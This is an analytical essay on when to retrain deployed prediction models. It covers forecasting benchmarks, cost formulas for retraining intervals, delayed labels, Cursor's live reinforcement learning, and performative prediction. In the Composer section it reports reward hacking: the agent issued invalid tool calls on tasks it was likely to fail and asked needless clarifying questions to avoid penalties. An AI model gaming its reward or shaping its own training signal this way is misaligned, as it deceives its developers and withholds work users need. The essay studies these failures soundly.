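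The two teams tied in one season, but either could still be modestly better, because the reported p-value implies an uncertainty of roughly six points in either direction. Professionals also took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. But for a cautious developer, it matters more that good bots now perform in the same range as skilled people. Judging from the spring 2026 survey, many of these bots are commercial models with search and some arithmetic added.

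The same kind of system also does well on ForecastBench. With search, several combined forecasts and the fixed correction, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction), but the difference is not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters on the benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

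The FutureEval bot makers did not have to train a model on each week's results, but some used recent models. In the survey of spring 2026 bots, the models used for the final forecasts included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, that season's questions concerned events between January and May 2026, and GPT-5.4's stated cutoff is August 2025. A bot using it therefore had knowledge that was five to nine months old, plus search results. Bots that used GPT-5.4 also tended to score higher than others (a correlation of 0.42), although this was again not significant after correction.

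Frequent replacement is itself a form of updating. When a bot maker switches to a newer commercial model, the bot gains more recent training text, better reasoning and whatever outcomes the developer trained the model on. Much of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from better reasoning, which older models lacked even when they were released, so that part of the improvement doesn't show that they became less accurate with age. But the contest can't separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of ageing, and it doesn't test a model that has been used for several years without being replaced.

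One bot's results give weak evidence about how an unchanged model performs over time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses, reports that Metaculus entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news search service in two successive seasons of the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. Among participants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, it placed 37th of 51 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 that autumn. Its standing improved although the model was several months older, but the questions and competitors had also changed.

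## How often does retraining pay?

Retraining pays when the errors it prevents would cost more than the update. As updates get cheaper, more frequent retraining becomes worthwhile, which pushes developers towards online training. This pressure is strong when outcomes arrive within minutes, as with ad clicks, but much weaker for forecasts of distant events, because even a model retrained every day could learn only from questions asked long ago.

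### The best interval in a simple case

Suppose each retrain costs c, and each day of age adds s to the model's daily loss. If the developer retrains every T days, the model is T/2 days old on average, so the average daily cost is

c/T + sT/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/s).

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real system.

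| Case | c | s | Best interval | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive retrain | 200 | 4 | 10 days | 40 |
| Cheap retrain | 2 | 4 | 1 day | 4 |
| Expensive retrain, plus a safety evaluation costing 600 | 800 | 4 | 20 days | 80 |
| Expensive retrain, with retrieval preventing three quarters of the daily loss | 200 | 1 | 20 days | 20 |

The best interval varies with the square root of the retraining cost, so making retraining a hundred times cheaper shortens the interval only tenfold. The average daily cost also changes slowly near its minimum. In the first case, retraining every 20 days instead of every 10 raises it from 40 to 50. A cautious developer could therefore accept a 25% higher cost to halve the number of new versions, each of which needs its own safety evaluation.

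Computing is only one part of the retraining cost c. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) also lists validation, governance and disruption to users. Some of these costs depend on company policy. If a developer drops the safety evaluation in the third case, retraining every 10 days looks best again.

The weakest assumption is that the loss grows steadily, since some models hardly degrade and others fail suddenly. If the daily loss in the first case stopped growing at 30, a model that was never retrained would lose 30 a day, and no retraining schedule could do better.

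For sudden changes, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a different rule, which is to retrain when

P(shift) > (cost of an unnecessary retrain) / (cost of missing a real shift).

If these costs are 200 and 1,000, the developer should retrain once the probability of a shift exceeds 20%. Adding the safety evaluation raises the threshold to 80%. The paper also recommends assuming a higher probability of a shift around events such as product launches and price changes. The developer causes some of these events, as when a bank changes its interest rates based on its model's predictions. In those cases, the rule makes retraining more likely just when the model has influenced the outcomes.

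### A year without retraining in retail

Retailers often retrain their sales forecasting models whenever new figures arrive. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested whether they need to, using 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. The study used ten types of model to forecast a full year of sales, with retraining schedules that ranged from weekly to never.

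Going without retraining raised the error in expected sales by less than 5% for nearly every model. On the weekly data, less frequent retraining improved accuracy. The models also forecast the range of likely sales, which retailers need to decide how much spare stock to hold. But on the Walmart data, these range forecasts got worse as retraining became less frequent, whichever model Zanotti used.

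Zanotti attributes this result to stable demand in both datasets. Many of the models also received recent sales figures as inputs, which probably helped. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that periodic retraining can cut computing costs by up to 75% without reducing accuracy. A retailer with stable demand and models that receive recent sales figures therefore has little reason to retrain often.

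### Forecasting whether a retrain will pay

The simple formula needs a known rate of ageing, which a developer rarely has. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the problem as a series of decisions. At the start of each period, the developer either keeps the current model or pays c for a new one. The total cost is

eN(αr + Σₜ pₜ), with α = c/(eN).

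Here N is the number of predictions in each period, e is the cost of one error, r is the number of retrains, and pₜ is the error rate in period t of the model then in use. The ratio α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. For example, if a model makes 1,000 predictions per period, each error costs 2 and a retrain costs 200, then α is 0.1. In that case, a retrain pays if it lowers the error rate by a total of more than 10 percentage points over the periods that follow, such as by two points in each of six periods.

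Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile over n periods:

r ≤ n − √(α/L).

L is the largest difference that one extra period of freshness makes to the error rate on the same data. The limit follows from the fact that, after r retrains, one more can save at most L(n − r)² in summed error rates, and it isn't worth buying if that is less than α. With eight periods and an L of 0.02, the formula rules out retraining altogether once α exceeds 0.98. (It is slightly too strict when retraining is almost free, because retraining in all n periods can then be best.)

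In practice the developer has to estimate L from past models, so the limit is a rule of thumb. It is also cautious. On one simulated dataset, it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, while a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future included no retraining once α reached about 0.5.

Regol and colleagues decide when to retrain by forecasting the accuracy of models that haven't been trained yet. They train models on a few past periods and test each on later ones, which gives 21 measurements in their main experiments. A linear regression then predicts the error rate from the date of the model, the date of the test, the gap between them and recent changes in the inputs. The method uses these predictions to estimate a range of total costs for retraining now and for waiting, and picks the option with the lower 95th percentile. This guards against bad outcomes rather than minimizing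 the average cost.

The main competing method was CARA, which was introduced earlier in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023). CARA is based on a "staleness cost" that gives more weight to errors on cases similar to the ones users are asking about. If an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, a change in the price of studio flats is no reason to retrain. CARA uses past data to set a threshold for the staleness cost, a threshold for its running total, or a fixed interval between retrainings.

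CARA saves money partly by tolerating errors. On a forest-cover dataset, its basic version retrained about 17 times on average across a range of retraining costs and answered 66% of queries correctly. ADWIN, a standard drift detector that looks for a change in the recent error rate, triggered 43 retrains and answered 80% correctly. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's averages do not support the claim in their summary that CARA is more accurate than drift detectors on real data.

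Regol and colleagues compared the methods on five real datasets and two simulated ones, over a range of retraining costs. Their method had the lowest total cost on six of the seven, while CARA did slightly better on flight delays. Most of the margins were small. On fake Yelp reviews, for example, their method scored 0.1293 and CARA scored 0.1294. The exception was a set of wildlife photographs, where their method scored 3.05 and the best rival scored 3.74.

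The new method still fell short of the best schedule possible with perfect foresight. On electricity prices with α at 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times on average over eight periods and was right 75% of the time, while the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and was right 83% of the time.

Recalibration is an alternative to keeping a model unchanged or retraining it. *Some models are useful, but when?* (Hoffman, Salerno and Leek, 2024) compares recalibration with refitting for researchers who use a model's predictions as data. It treats both as investments. Recalibration takes fewer resources but leaves the model exposed to further drift, while refitting takes more but avoids that risk.

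### Updating after every case

The largest experiment on retraining schedules suggests that the schedule may not matter if a model can learn from each case as it arrives. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations on artificial data, records of network intrusions and LendingClub loans. They compared three policies with never retraining:

- retraining at fixed intervals
- retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold
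- retraining when ADWIN detected a change

In half of the design, the model also adjusted slightly after every case, while in the other half it stayed frozen between retrains. The table shows average accuracy after the drift began.

| Data | Small updates, no retraining (%) | Frozen, no retraining (%) | Frozen between retrains at fixed intervals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 77.4 | 50.5 | 65.8 |
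| Network intrusions | 96.0 | 28.7 | 84.4 |
| LendingClub loans | 71.5 | 48.9 | 70.4 |

With small updates, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a practically significant difference, which Dasari defined as more than two percentage points together with a sufficiently large standardised effect. Without small updates, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed one. In that case, accuracy differed by 15 to 55 points between fixed-interval retraining and never retraining, and by an average of 4 to 13 points between the best and worst of the three active policies.

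Retraining at fixed intervals beat both the error threshold and ADWIN when drift was abrupt or gradual. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and the error threshold used about 70% of its retrains on random fluctuations before the drift began. ADWIN was not sensitive enough and missed much of the gradual drift.

Dasari advises adding small updates first and deciding on schedules later. This is a strong engineering argument for online training, but the experiment favoured that approach. The model was a simple linear classifier, for which many small updates achieve much the same as a full retrain. The correct label arrived immediately after each prediction, whereas real loans take years to resolve.

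Much of the drift was also artificial. Dasari added abrupt, gradual or recurring changes to the real records, which probably explains why the frozen loan model did worse than chance. Shoeibi and colleagues had found that real LendingClub models ranked borrowers as well after three years as before. Dasari left out real datasets that did not suit the experiment. In one of these, which contained card transactions, 190 of 428 inputs had shifted, but accuracy did not consistently fall.

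In the artificial data, the fixed-interval policy's performance fell by less than one percentage point under abrupt or gradual drift when the delay between starting a retrain and deploying the result rose from 11 steps to 520, about 5% of the whole run. That is reassuring for anyone who wants time to test a new version. But the simulation did not allow a new retrain to start until the previous one was in use, so it skipped every second retrain when the delay was longer than the interval. Similarly, a company whose safety evaluation takes five weeks can't release a new model every month unless it tests several versions at once.

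### Outcomes that arrive too late

The simple formula assumes that a newly trained model is fully up to date. If outcomes arrive d days after the predictions, the newest examples are already d days old, and the average daily cost becomes

c/T + s(T/2 + d).

The additional cost, sd, is the same for every T, so no schedule can remove it. The answer to a question about the unemployment rate in six months' time won't be known for six months. A developer who retrained on such questions every 10 days would be using lessons 185 days old on average, and retraining every day would reduce that only to about 180 days.

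Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how delayed labels affect accuracy on streams of images. One task was to work out where a photograph was taken, with the model learning from a new batch at each step. Its accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived immediately and 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late. A delay of 10 steps caused about half of that loss. More computing power recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

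Images arrive before their labels, so Csaba and colleagues also tried learning from the unlabelled ones. None of the 12 existing methods they considered beat training on the late labels alone with the same computing budget. Their own method, which revisits old labelled images that resemble the newest ones, recovered 87% of the accuracy lost to the delay on photographs of landmarks at the longest delay. It recovered 16% on the location task and nothing on yearbook portraits.

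The delay also hides the need for an update. *DT-GOL* (2026) describes a "blind adaptation" zone, the period after a change when the data already follow the new pattern but no labels from it have arrived. A drift detector that relies on errors can't detect the change during this period, which lasts six months for six-month forecasts.

Questions with a deadline cause a further problem, because the "yes" answers tend to arrive first. Suppose a developer asks whether each of 100 events will happen within six months, and 20 of them do, spread evenly over the period. After three months, 10 questions have resolved as "yes" and none as "no". A model trained on those 10 would learn to predict "yes" every time. To avoid this, the developer has to wait until all 100 questions have resolved, even though some of the answers are already known.

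Current systems avoid long delays by training on questions about the near future. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models every day on questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. Even then, the system could not retrieve answers to an average of 35.65% of the questions when it checked, and it discarded them. The models improved over eight days of training, but the test questions were also due to resolve within about a day, so the results give little indication of how well the training would carry over to events six months away.

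Outcomes may not need to be very recent to be useful for training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025 and horizons of up to several weeks. They trained it after the events had resolved, using only news from before each forecast date as input. On 293 Metaculus questions from February 2025 onwards, this training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The improvement therefore carried over to later questions, as we would expect if the model had mostly learned to weigh evidence and state its confidence properly. Turtel and colleagues didn't test how long the improvement lasts. If it lasts for years, a developer could train once on old outcomes and rely on retrieval after that.

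With retrieval, a model can use new information before the outcome it is forecasting is known. A model forecasting unemployment six months ahead can use the figures published this morning, along with any news of factory closures. The outcomes of this morning's forecasts won't be known for six months, so neither retrieval nor nightly training can use them yet.

### The cost that nobody counts

These cost functions all count computing, staff time, deployment risk and prediction errors, but none accounts for the predictor's influence on outcomes. They therefore assign the same cost to retraining on outcomes the predictor helped to cause as to retraining on outcomes it can't affect, such as rain.

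The choice of objective can greatly change how often a system retrains a model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli and Ji, 2026) describes a system that learns when to update a model of flight delays. Its reward is the change in performance minus the running time and a fixed penalty for each update. The system made about 169 updates with accuracy as the performance measure, but about 8 with F1, which depends on finding the delayed flights without too many false alarms. The underlying model was barely better than chance, so this is poor evidence for either schedule.

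In the objective that Regol and colleagues use, any drop in the error rate counts as an improvement, even if the model's own influence on outcomes caused it. If a bank retrains its model and the resulting interest rates cause some of the defaults the model predicted, those defaults would count in favor of retraining.

One remedy could be to add a charge for influence to c. A charge of 600 per retrain would lengthen the best interval from 10 days to 20, just as the safety evaluation did. But the harm may depend on how many influenced outcomes the model learns from, and a developer who retrains monthly on all the new outcomes uses as many as one who retrains daily. The charge would then be the same per day under either schedule and wouldn't change the best interval. Retraining less often gives the developer more time to inspect the data, but it reduces the model's exposure only if the developer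 then excludes influenced outcomes.

Research on predictions that change their own data comes closest to dealing with this. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between updating a model's parameters and deploying the updated model, because only deployment changes the data that follow. A developer can deploy after every update or make several updates first, and which works better depends on how strongly the predictions affect the outcomes. But the paper judges the two approaches by how quickly the model settles, and does not account for how the model's predictions affect people in the meantime.

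## Who already trains deployed models on live outcomes?

Some companies, such as ByteDance, already deploy a new version of their click-prediction models after nearly every update, and the practice has spread to language models that write code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains two of its models on users' reactions and can release new versions several times a day. Developers of forecasting models also train on real outcomes, but usually on past events that their models could not have affected. General assistants such as Claude mostly keep the same weights between releases.

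### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day. This gives Cursor a very large record of which suggestions programmers accept.

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so Cursor set out to raise the share that programmers accept. It could have added a separate model to filter out weak suggestions. Instead, it trained Tab itself by reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if it earned a high reward. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

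0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so a suggestion is worth showing only if that chance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This method requires on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. After each update, Cursor therefore has to deploy the new version and collect users' reactions to it before updating the model again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

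The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

Acceptance is a poor test of whether Tab predicted correctly, because a suggestion can change what the programmer does. Someone about to write a function one way may accept a version that works differently, and that will count as a success. Cursor could measure prediction alone by hiding some suggestions and comparing them with what people typed. But a suggestion may be better than what the programmer had in mind, so changing what programmers write is often part of Tab's purpose.

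### Composer and its broken tool calls

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if performance has not dropped significantly.

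In a live comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, real users saw modest gains. The share of edits that stayed in their code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to get reward in ways its developers had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The model reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model succeeds on 20% of hard tasks. Attempting a hard task then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0, so the model gets more reward by issuing the invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

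In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are useful when an instruction is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged needless ones. Cursor's engineers changed the reward after they noticed that the share of responses containing edits had begun to fall steeply.

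In both cases, Composer's behavior determined which of its failures reached the training data. It had not become better at the tasks or changed what users wanted. This is not quite an influence channel, but it affects training similarly, because the model gets a better score by altering the signal used to evaluate it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That is a fair argument for a coding agent, since a programmer will notice when code doesn't get written, although in the second case the engineers' monitoring caught the problem. It is much less reassuring for a forecaster, because a reader whose own actions helped a forecast come true will see only that the forecast was accurate.

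### Forecasters trained on past events

The forecasters closest to this kind of training learn from questions that have already resolved. In the Future-as-Label experiment, Turtel and colleagues had their model make four separate forecasts for each question. Each forecast p earned the log score,

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Training then favored the reasoning behind forecasts that beat the average of the four. If the event happened and the forecasts were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, their scores would be about −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11. The average is −0.30, so training would reinforce the last two.

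This training lowered the model's Brier score on Metaculus questions and cut its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.22 to 0.10. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but without this training.

All four forecasts are scored against the same outcome y, which was settled before training began, so the model can improve its score only by moving p closer to y. A separate frozen model determines what happened without seeing the forecasts, so the forecaster can't influence that judgment either. Other forecasters may still have influenced the events, for example if published polls affected an election, but the model in training earns no reward for effects of its own.

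This protection would disappear if a developer published the model's forecasts and later trained on the same questions. Suppose the developer publishes a forecast that a bill has an 80% chance of passing, a few undecided legislators join what looks like the winning side, and the bill passes. When the developer replays the question a year later, forecasts near 100% score highest, even if the bill would have failed without the published forecast. Replay is therefore safe only if the forecaster could not have affected the event, however old the event is. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback loops during deployment, but their experiment did not include one.

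In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. They used filters to remove anything published after the forecast date, and the reward was one minus the Brier score. On 265 later questions the model had a Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. The difference is negligible, though the paper presents it as beating the frontier, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The market price, which the models were not given, scored 0.189.

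The improvement in calibration is more convincing. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also submitted forecasts on nearly 100% of questions, up from 79%. The reward encouraged it to submit, since failing to do so earned 0.55 and a forecast of 50% always earned 0.75. Han and colleagues similarly gave invalid answers the lowest possible reward in FutureWorld. Both designs close the loophole that Composer exploited with its broken tool calls.

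*Forecast-Dojo* provides 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and an archive of 18.8 million news articles for replaying them. In its training experiment, a smaller model learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate transcripts of a larger model's research and forecasts on 1,028 of the events. The smaller model's Brier score on 230 later events fell from 0.924 to 0.749. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, and the market scored 0.498. These scores add up the errors over every possible answer, so they run higher than the Brier scores used elsewhere. The smaller model also learned to make 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4, so much of the gain may come from doing more research. The experiment shows that a forecaster can improve by copying a better one, but it isn't evidence about training on outcomes because it did not reward accurate forecasts.

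FutureWorld is the only one of these systems that trains on events still undecided when the model makes its forecast. Each day it asks questions about the next day. The forecasts stay inside the experiment, so they have almost no chance to influence anything. A developer could run the same loop with a public forecaster without changing the training code.

### General assistants between releases

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers of today's large language models train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. The deployed model's weights do not change in response to its conversations. A conversation can still affect a later version through periodic retraining, if the developer includes it in the next training set. The Initiative cautions that companies disclose little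 about how often they update their models.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as seeing some evidence that the problem of continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

In September 2026, researchers at smaller companies still described continual learning as unsolved. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of Zyphra imagined a world in 2036 that AI had not transformed, and said one explanation could be that continual learning had proved extremely hard. John Schulman of Thinking Machines agreed with the overall picture. Patel had chosen guests from relatively open companies because they could speak on the record, so their views are weak evidence about unpublished work at the largest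 laboratories.

Developers may be able to get most of the benefit of training on fresh outcomes without changing the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (an essay on LessWrong) describes how systems keep notes and other records outside a frozen model, and considers whether larger contexts and better retrieval could be enough, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Forecasting bots that combine commercial models with search are already good evidence for this view.

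### The argument for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that it is a mistake to freeze a deployed system that still receives a reliable measure of its performance. In their view, the world is too complex for an agent with limited memory and computing power to learn the best behavior before deployment. Rewards continue after deployment, so an agent that stops learning misses improvements it could have made. Their argument concerns agents that choose actions, not predictors in general.

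They add that the world will keep changing around the agent as outside conditions shift, developers revise their goals, and situations arise that never appeared in training. The agent's own actions also change what it faces, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.

Their clearest example of this last kind is Lyft, the American ride-hailing company. In 2021, Lyft began using the results of live matches to update its system for matching drivers with passengers. Every match moves a driver across the city, which affects the matches available next. Before releasing the system everywhere, Lyft tested it by switching back and forth between policies and comparing the results. The system brought in over $30 million in additional revenue a year.

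Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a form of adaptation. They object that people usually decide when it happens, whereas a continual learner could choose the time and direction of its own updates. That human decision is valuable for safety because it gives people a chance to inspect the new outcomes and test the new version.

They also consider the argument that a fixed system is safer because developers can test it exhaustively. They reply that a fixed system will either degrade, perhaps dangerously, or need human intervention, which has its own risks. That is true, but it doesn't show that a system that keeps learning is safer. Which is safer depends on how fast the fixed system degrades, and many fixed predictors lose little accuracy over a year or more.

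Their advice to developers is more cautious than the title. They recommend investing in continual learning if a system receives regular feedback, gets worse without intervention, and can't rely on periodic retraining because it is slow, expensive or inadequate. Zanotti's forecasts of expected retail sales would not meet the second condition, since they barely got worse after a year without retraining. Forecasts of events six months away have difficulty meeting the first, because their feedback comes so late. If a predictor has influenced the outcomes it predicts, the feedback may be regular but untrustworthy.

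Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor Tab's results as an example of what continual learning can achieve. But Cursor compared a newly trained model with its predecessor, so the gain could have come from a single round of training on acceptances. To measure the value of continual training, Cursor would have to freeze a copy of the new model and compare it over time with the version that keeps learning.

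### Learning from conversations and experience

Other researchers are developing ways for general language models to learn from their use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Microsoft that needs no numerical reward. The developer collects transcripts of a deployed model attempting tasks, and the model writes down general lessons from them. A frozen copy of the model answers with access to these lessons, and the developer trains the model to give the same answers without them. The developer then deploys the improved model and repeats the process.

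Over successive rounds, the models solved more levels of two puzzle games, and in one test their responses shrank to about 70% of their original length. The models had to discover the rules themselves. Because those rules never changed, the experiment shows that a model can learn from experience but doesn't show that it can keep up with drift.

Users' replies are another source of training data. If someone complains that an answer is too formal, the model can usually write a better one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns this into a training method by comparing the original answer with what the model would have written if it had already seen the complaint. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also uses a profile of each user, built from past conversations, to judge which answer that person would prefer.

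Both methods learned from WildChat, a collection of logged conversations, so their training resembles the replay of past forecasting questions. In live use, the model's answers would affect the replies it learns from next. It is also hard to decide which replies justify a lasting change to the model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single reply may call for several changes, each for a different task, or may give no reliable reason to change the model at all.

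### Is drift the reason?

Drift is seldom the main reason that developers give for training on outcomes or user reactions.

| System or proposal | Main stated reasons | Drift as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Fewer unwanted suggestions; a training method that needs on-policy data | None given |
| Composer | Simulated users are unrealistic; on-policy data; adaptation to particular organisations | None given |
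| Future-as-Label | Outcomes provide labels without human annotators | None given |
| *Do Your Own Research* | Teaching a model to search, using answers that researchers can check | None given |
| FutureWorld | Plentiful labels, no leaked answers, keeping up with a changing world | One of the main reasons |
| Online Experiential Learning | Experience from deployment otherwise goes to waste | A minor one |
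| Behdin and colleagues | The world is too complex to learn in advance, and it changes | One of several |

Even Behdin and colleagues rate unfamiliar code as the main reason for Tab's continual learning, and changes in its environment as a background factor. They also note that the training algorithm requires Tab's rapid cycle. The algorithm needs reactions to the latest version, even though programming does not change every two hours.

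Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. An agent might therefore have to keep learning even if the world did not change.

Cursor also improves its models in ways other than live training. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that version's gains to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

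These stated reasons are imperfect evidence. Company posts are partly promotional, and a model that its developer replaces every few hours never becomes old enough for anyone to notice drift. Drift does motivate advertising companies, which have measured how much worse day-old weights perform. FutureWorld also cites drift as a motive, but its experiment can't show that fresh outcomes helped. Han and colleagues tested every daily version on the same 500 questions, and the later versions had more training. A comparison with a model trained for just as long on older outcomes would separate the effect of fresh outcomes from the effect of more training.

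If developers mainly want cheap labels, personalisation and on-policy data, better retrieval will not remove the pressure to train on live outcomes, because a frozen model does not learn from those outcomes even if it has perfect access to current facts.

Cursor needs live users to collect on-policy data, because a programmer's reaction to a suggestion doesn't exist until the programmer sees it. A forecasting model can instead answer a question from last year, whose outcome is already known, and be scored immediately. The data are still on-policy because the current version makes the forecast, and the label takes almost no effort to obtain.

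The supply of suitable questions is limited. To rule out hindsight, Future-as-Label and *Do Your Own Research* use only training events from after the base model was trained, and *Forecast-Dojo* starts its training data just after the student model's release. Each new base model therefore needs fresh outcomes, even if the link between evidence and outcome has not changed. If the developer was publishing forecasts during that period, an earlier version of the model may have helped bring about some of those outcomes.

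## How does training on fresh outcomes let a predictor's influence in?

Training a model on outcomes it helped to cause doesn't necessarily teach it to cause more of them. If a developer fits the next version to whatever happened, the new forecasts reflect the effects of the old ones, but training doesn't reward any forecast for changing events. Training does reward this when the developer keeps, copies or reinforces the forecasts that scored best on the outcomes that followed them. The same outcomes and scoring rule can therefore push a forecaster in opposite directions, depending on which method the developer uses.

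### A forecast that moves its own event

Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes a probability p that a bill will pass, and undecided legislators tend to join what looks like the winning side. The actual chance that the bill passes is

q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

A forecast of 0% gives the bill a 10% chance of passing, and a forecast of 100% gives it a 90% chance. Few real forecasts have this much influence, but a strong effect is easier to follow. The forecaster predicts the outcomes of a long series of similar bills, and its developer retrains it after each batch.

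Perdomo and colleagues built the standard framework for such cases, called performative prediction. It uses a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In the example, θ is the single number p, and D(p) is a coin that lands on "pass" with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The map can also cover changes in the inputs, as when loan applicants adjust what they report to suit a bank's model. The basic version assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, so it leaves out exogenous drift and any lasting effect of earlier forecasts.

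Retraining then means repeatedly choosing the parameters that best fit the data from the last deployment:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

If the forecaster first gives bills a 20% chance of passing, 26% of them pass, and the version retrained on those outcomes forecasts 26%. That forecast raises the pass rate to 30.8%, and so on.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of passing | Expected Brier score |
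|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 26% | 0.196 |
| 26% (after one retrain) | 30.8% | 0.215 |
| 30.8% (after two) | 34.6% | 0.228 |
| 46.8% (after ten) | 47.4% | 0.249 |
| 50% (limit) | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0% or 100% (never reached) | 10% or 90% | 0.100 |

Every retrain brings the forecast closer to the true chance and makes the Brier score worse, because the bills themselves become harder to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if

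εβ/γ < 1.

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the parameters move, β measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards away from its minimum. Later work such as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on the same condition. For the Brier score in this example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.8, so the ratio is 0.8. Each retrain therefore leaves the forecast 80% as far from 50% as it was before, and after 16 rounds it is within one percentage point of 50%.

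### Stable and optimal forecasts

The 50% forecast is performatively stable, which means that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A developer who retrains on those data gets the same forecast back. A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts too. In symbols,

- θ is stable if it minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)] over all θ′, with z drawn from D(θ)
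- θ is optimal if it minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In the example, the expected Brier score of a published forecast is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² = 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)².

The forecaster's loss is highest at a forecast of exactly 50% and lowest at 0% and 100%, where it is 0.10. But refitting moves the forecast away from either extreme. If the forecaster says 100%, then 90% of bills pass, so a refit lowers the forecast to 90%. The next refit lowers it to 82%, and later ones eventually return it to 50%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that an optimal model need not be the best fit to the data it helps produce.

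Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, divide the live loss of a new model θ into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, the live loss is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

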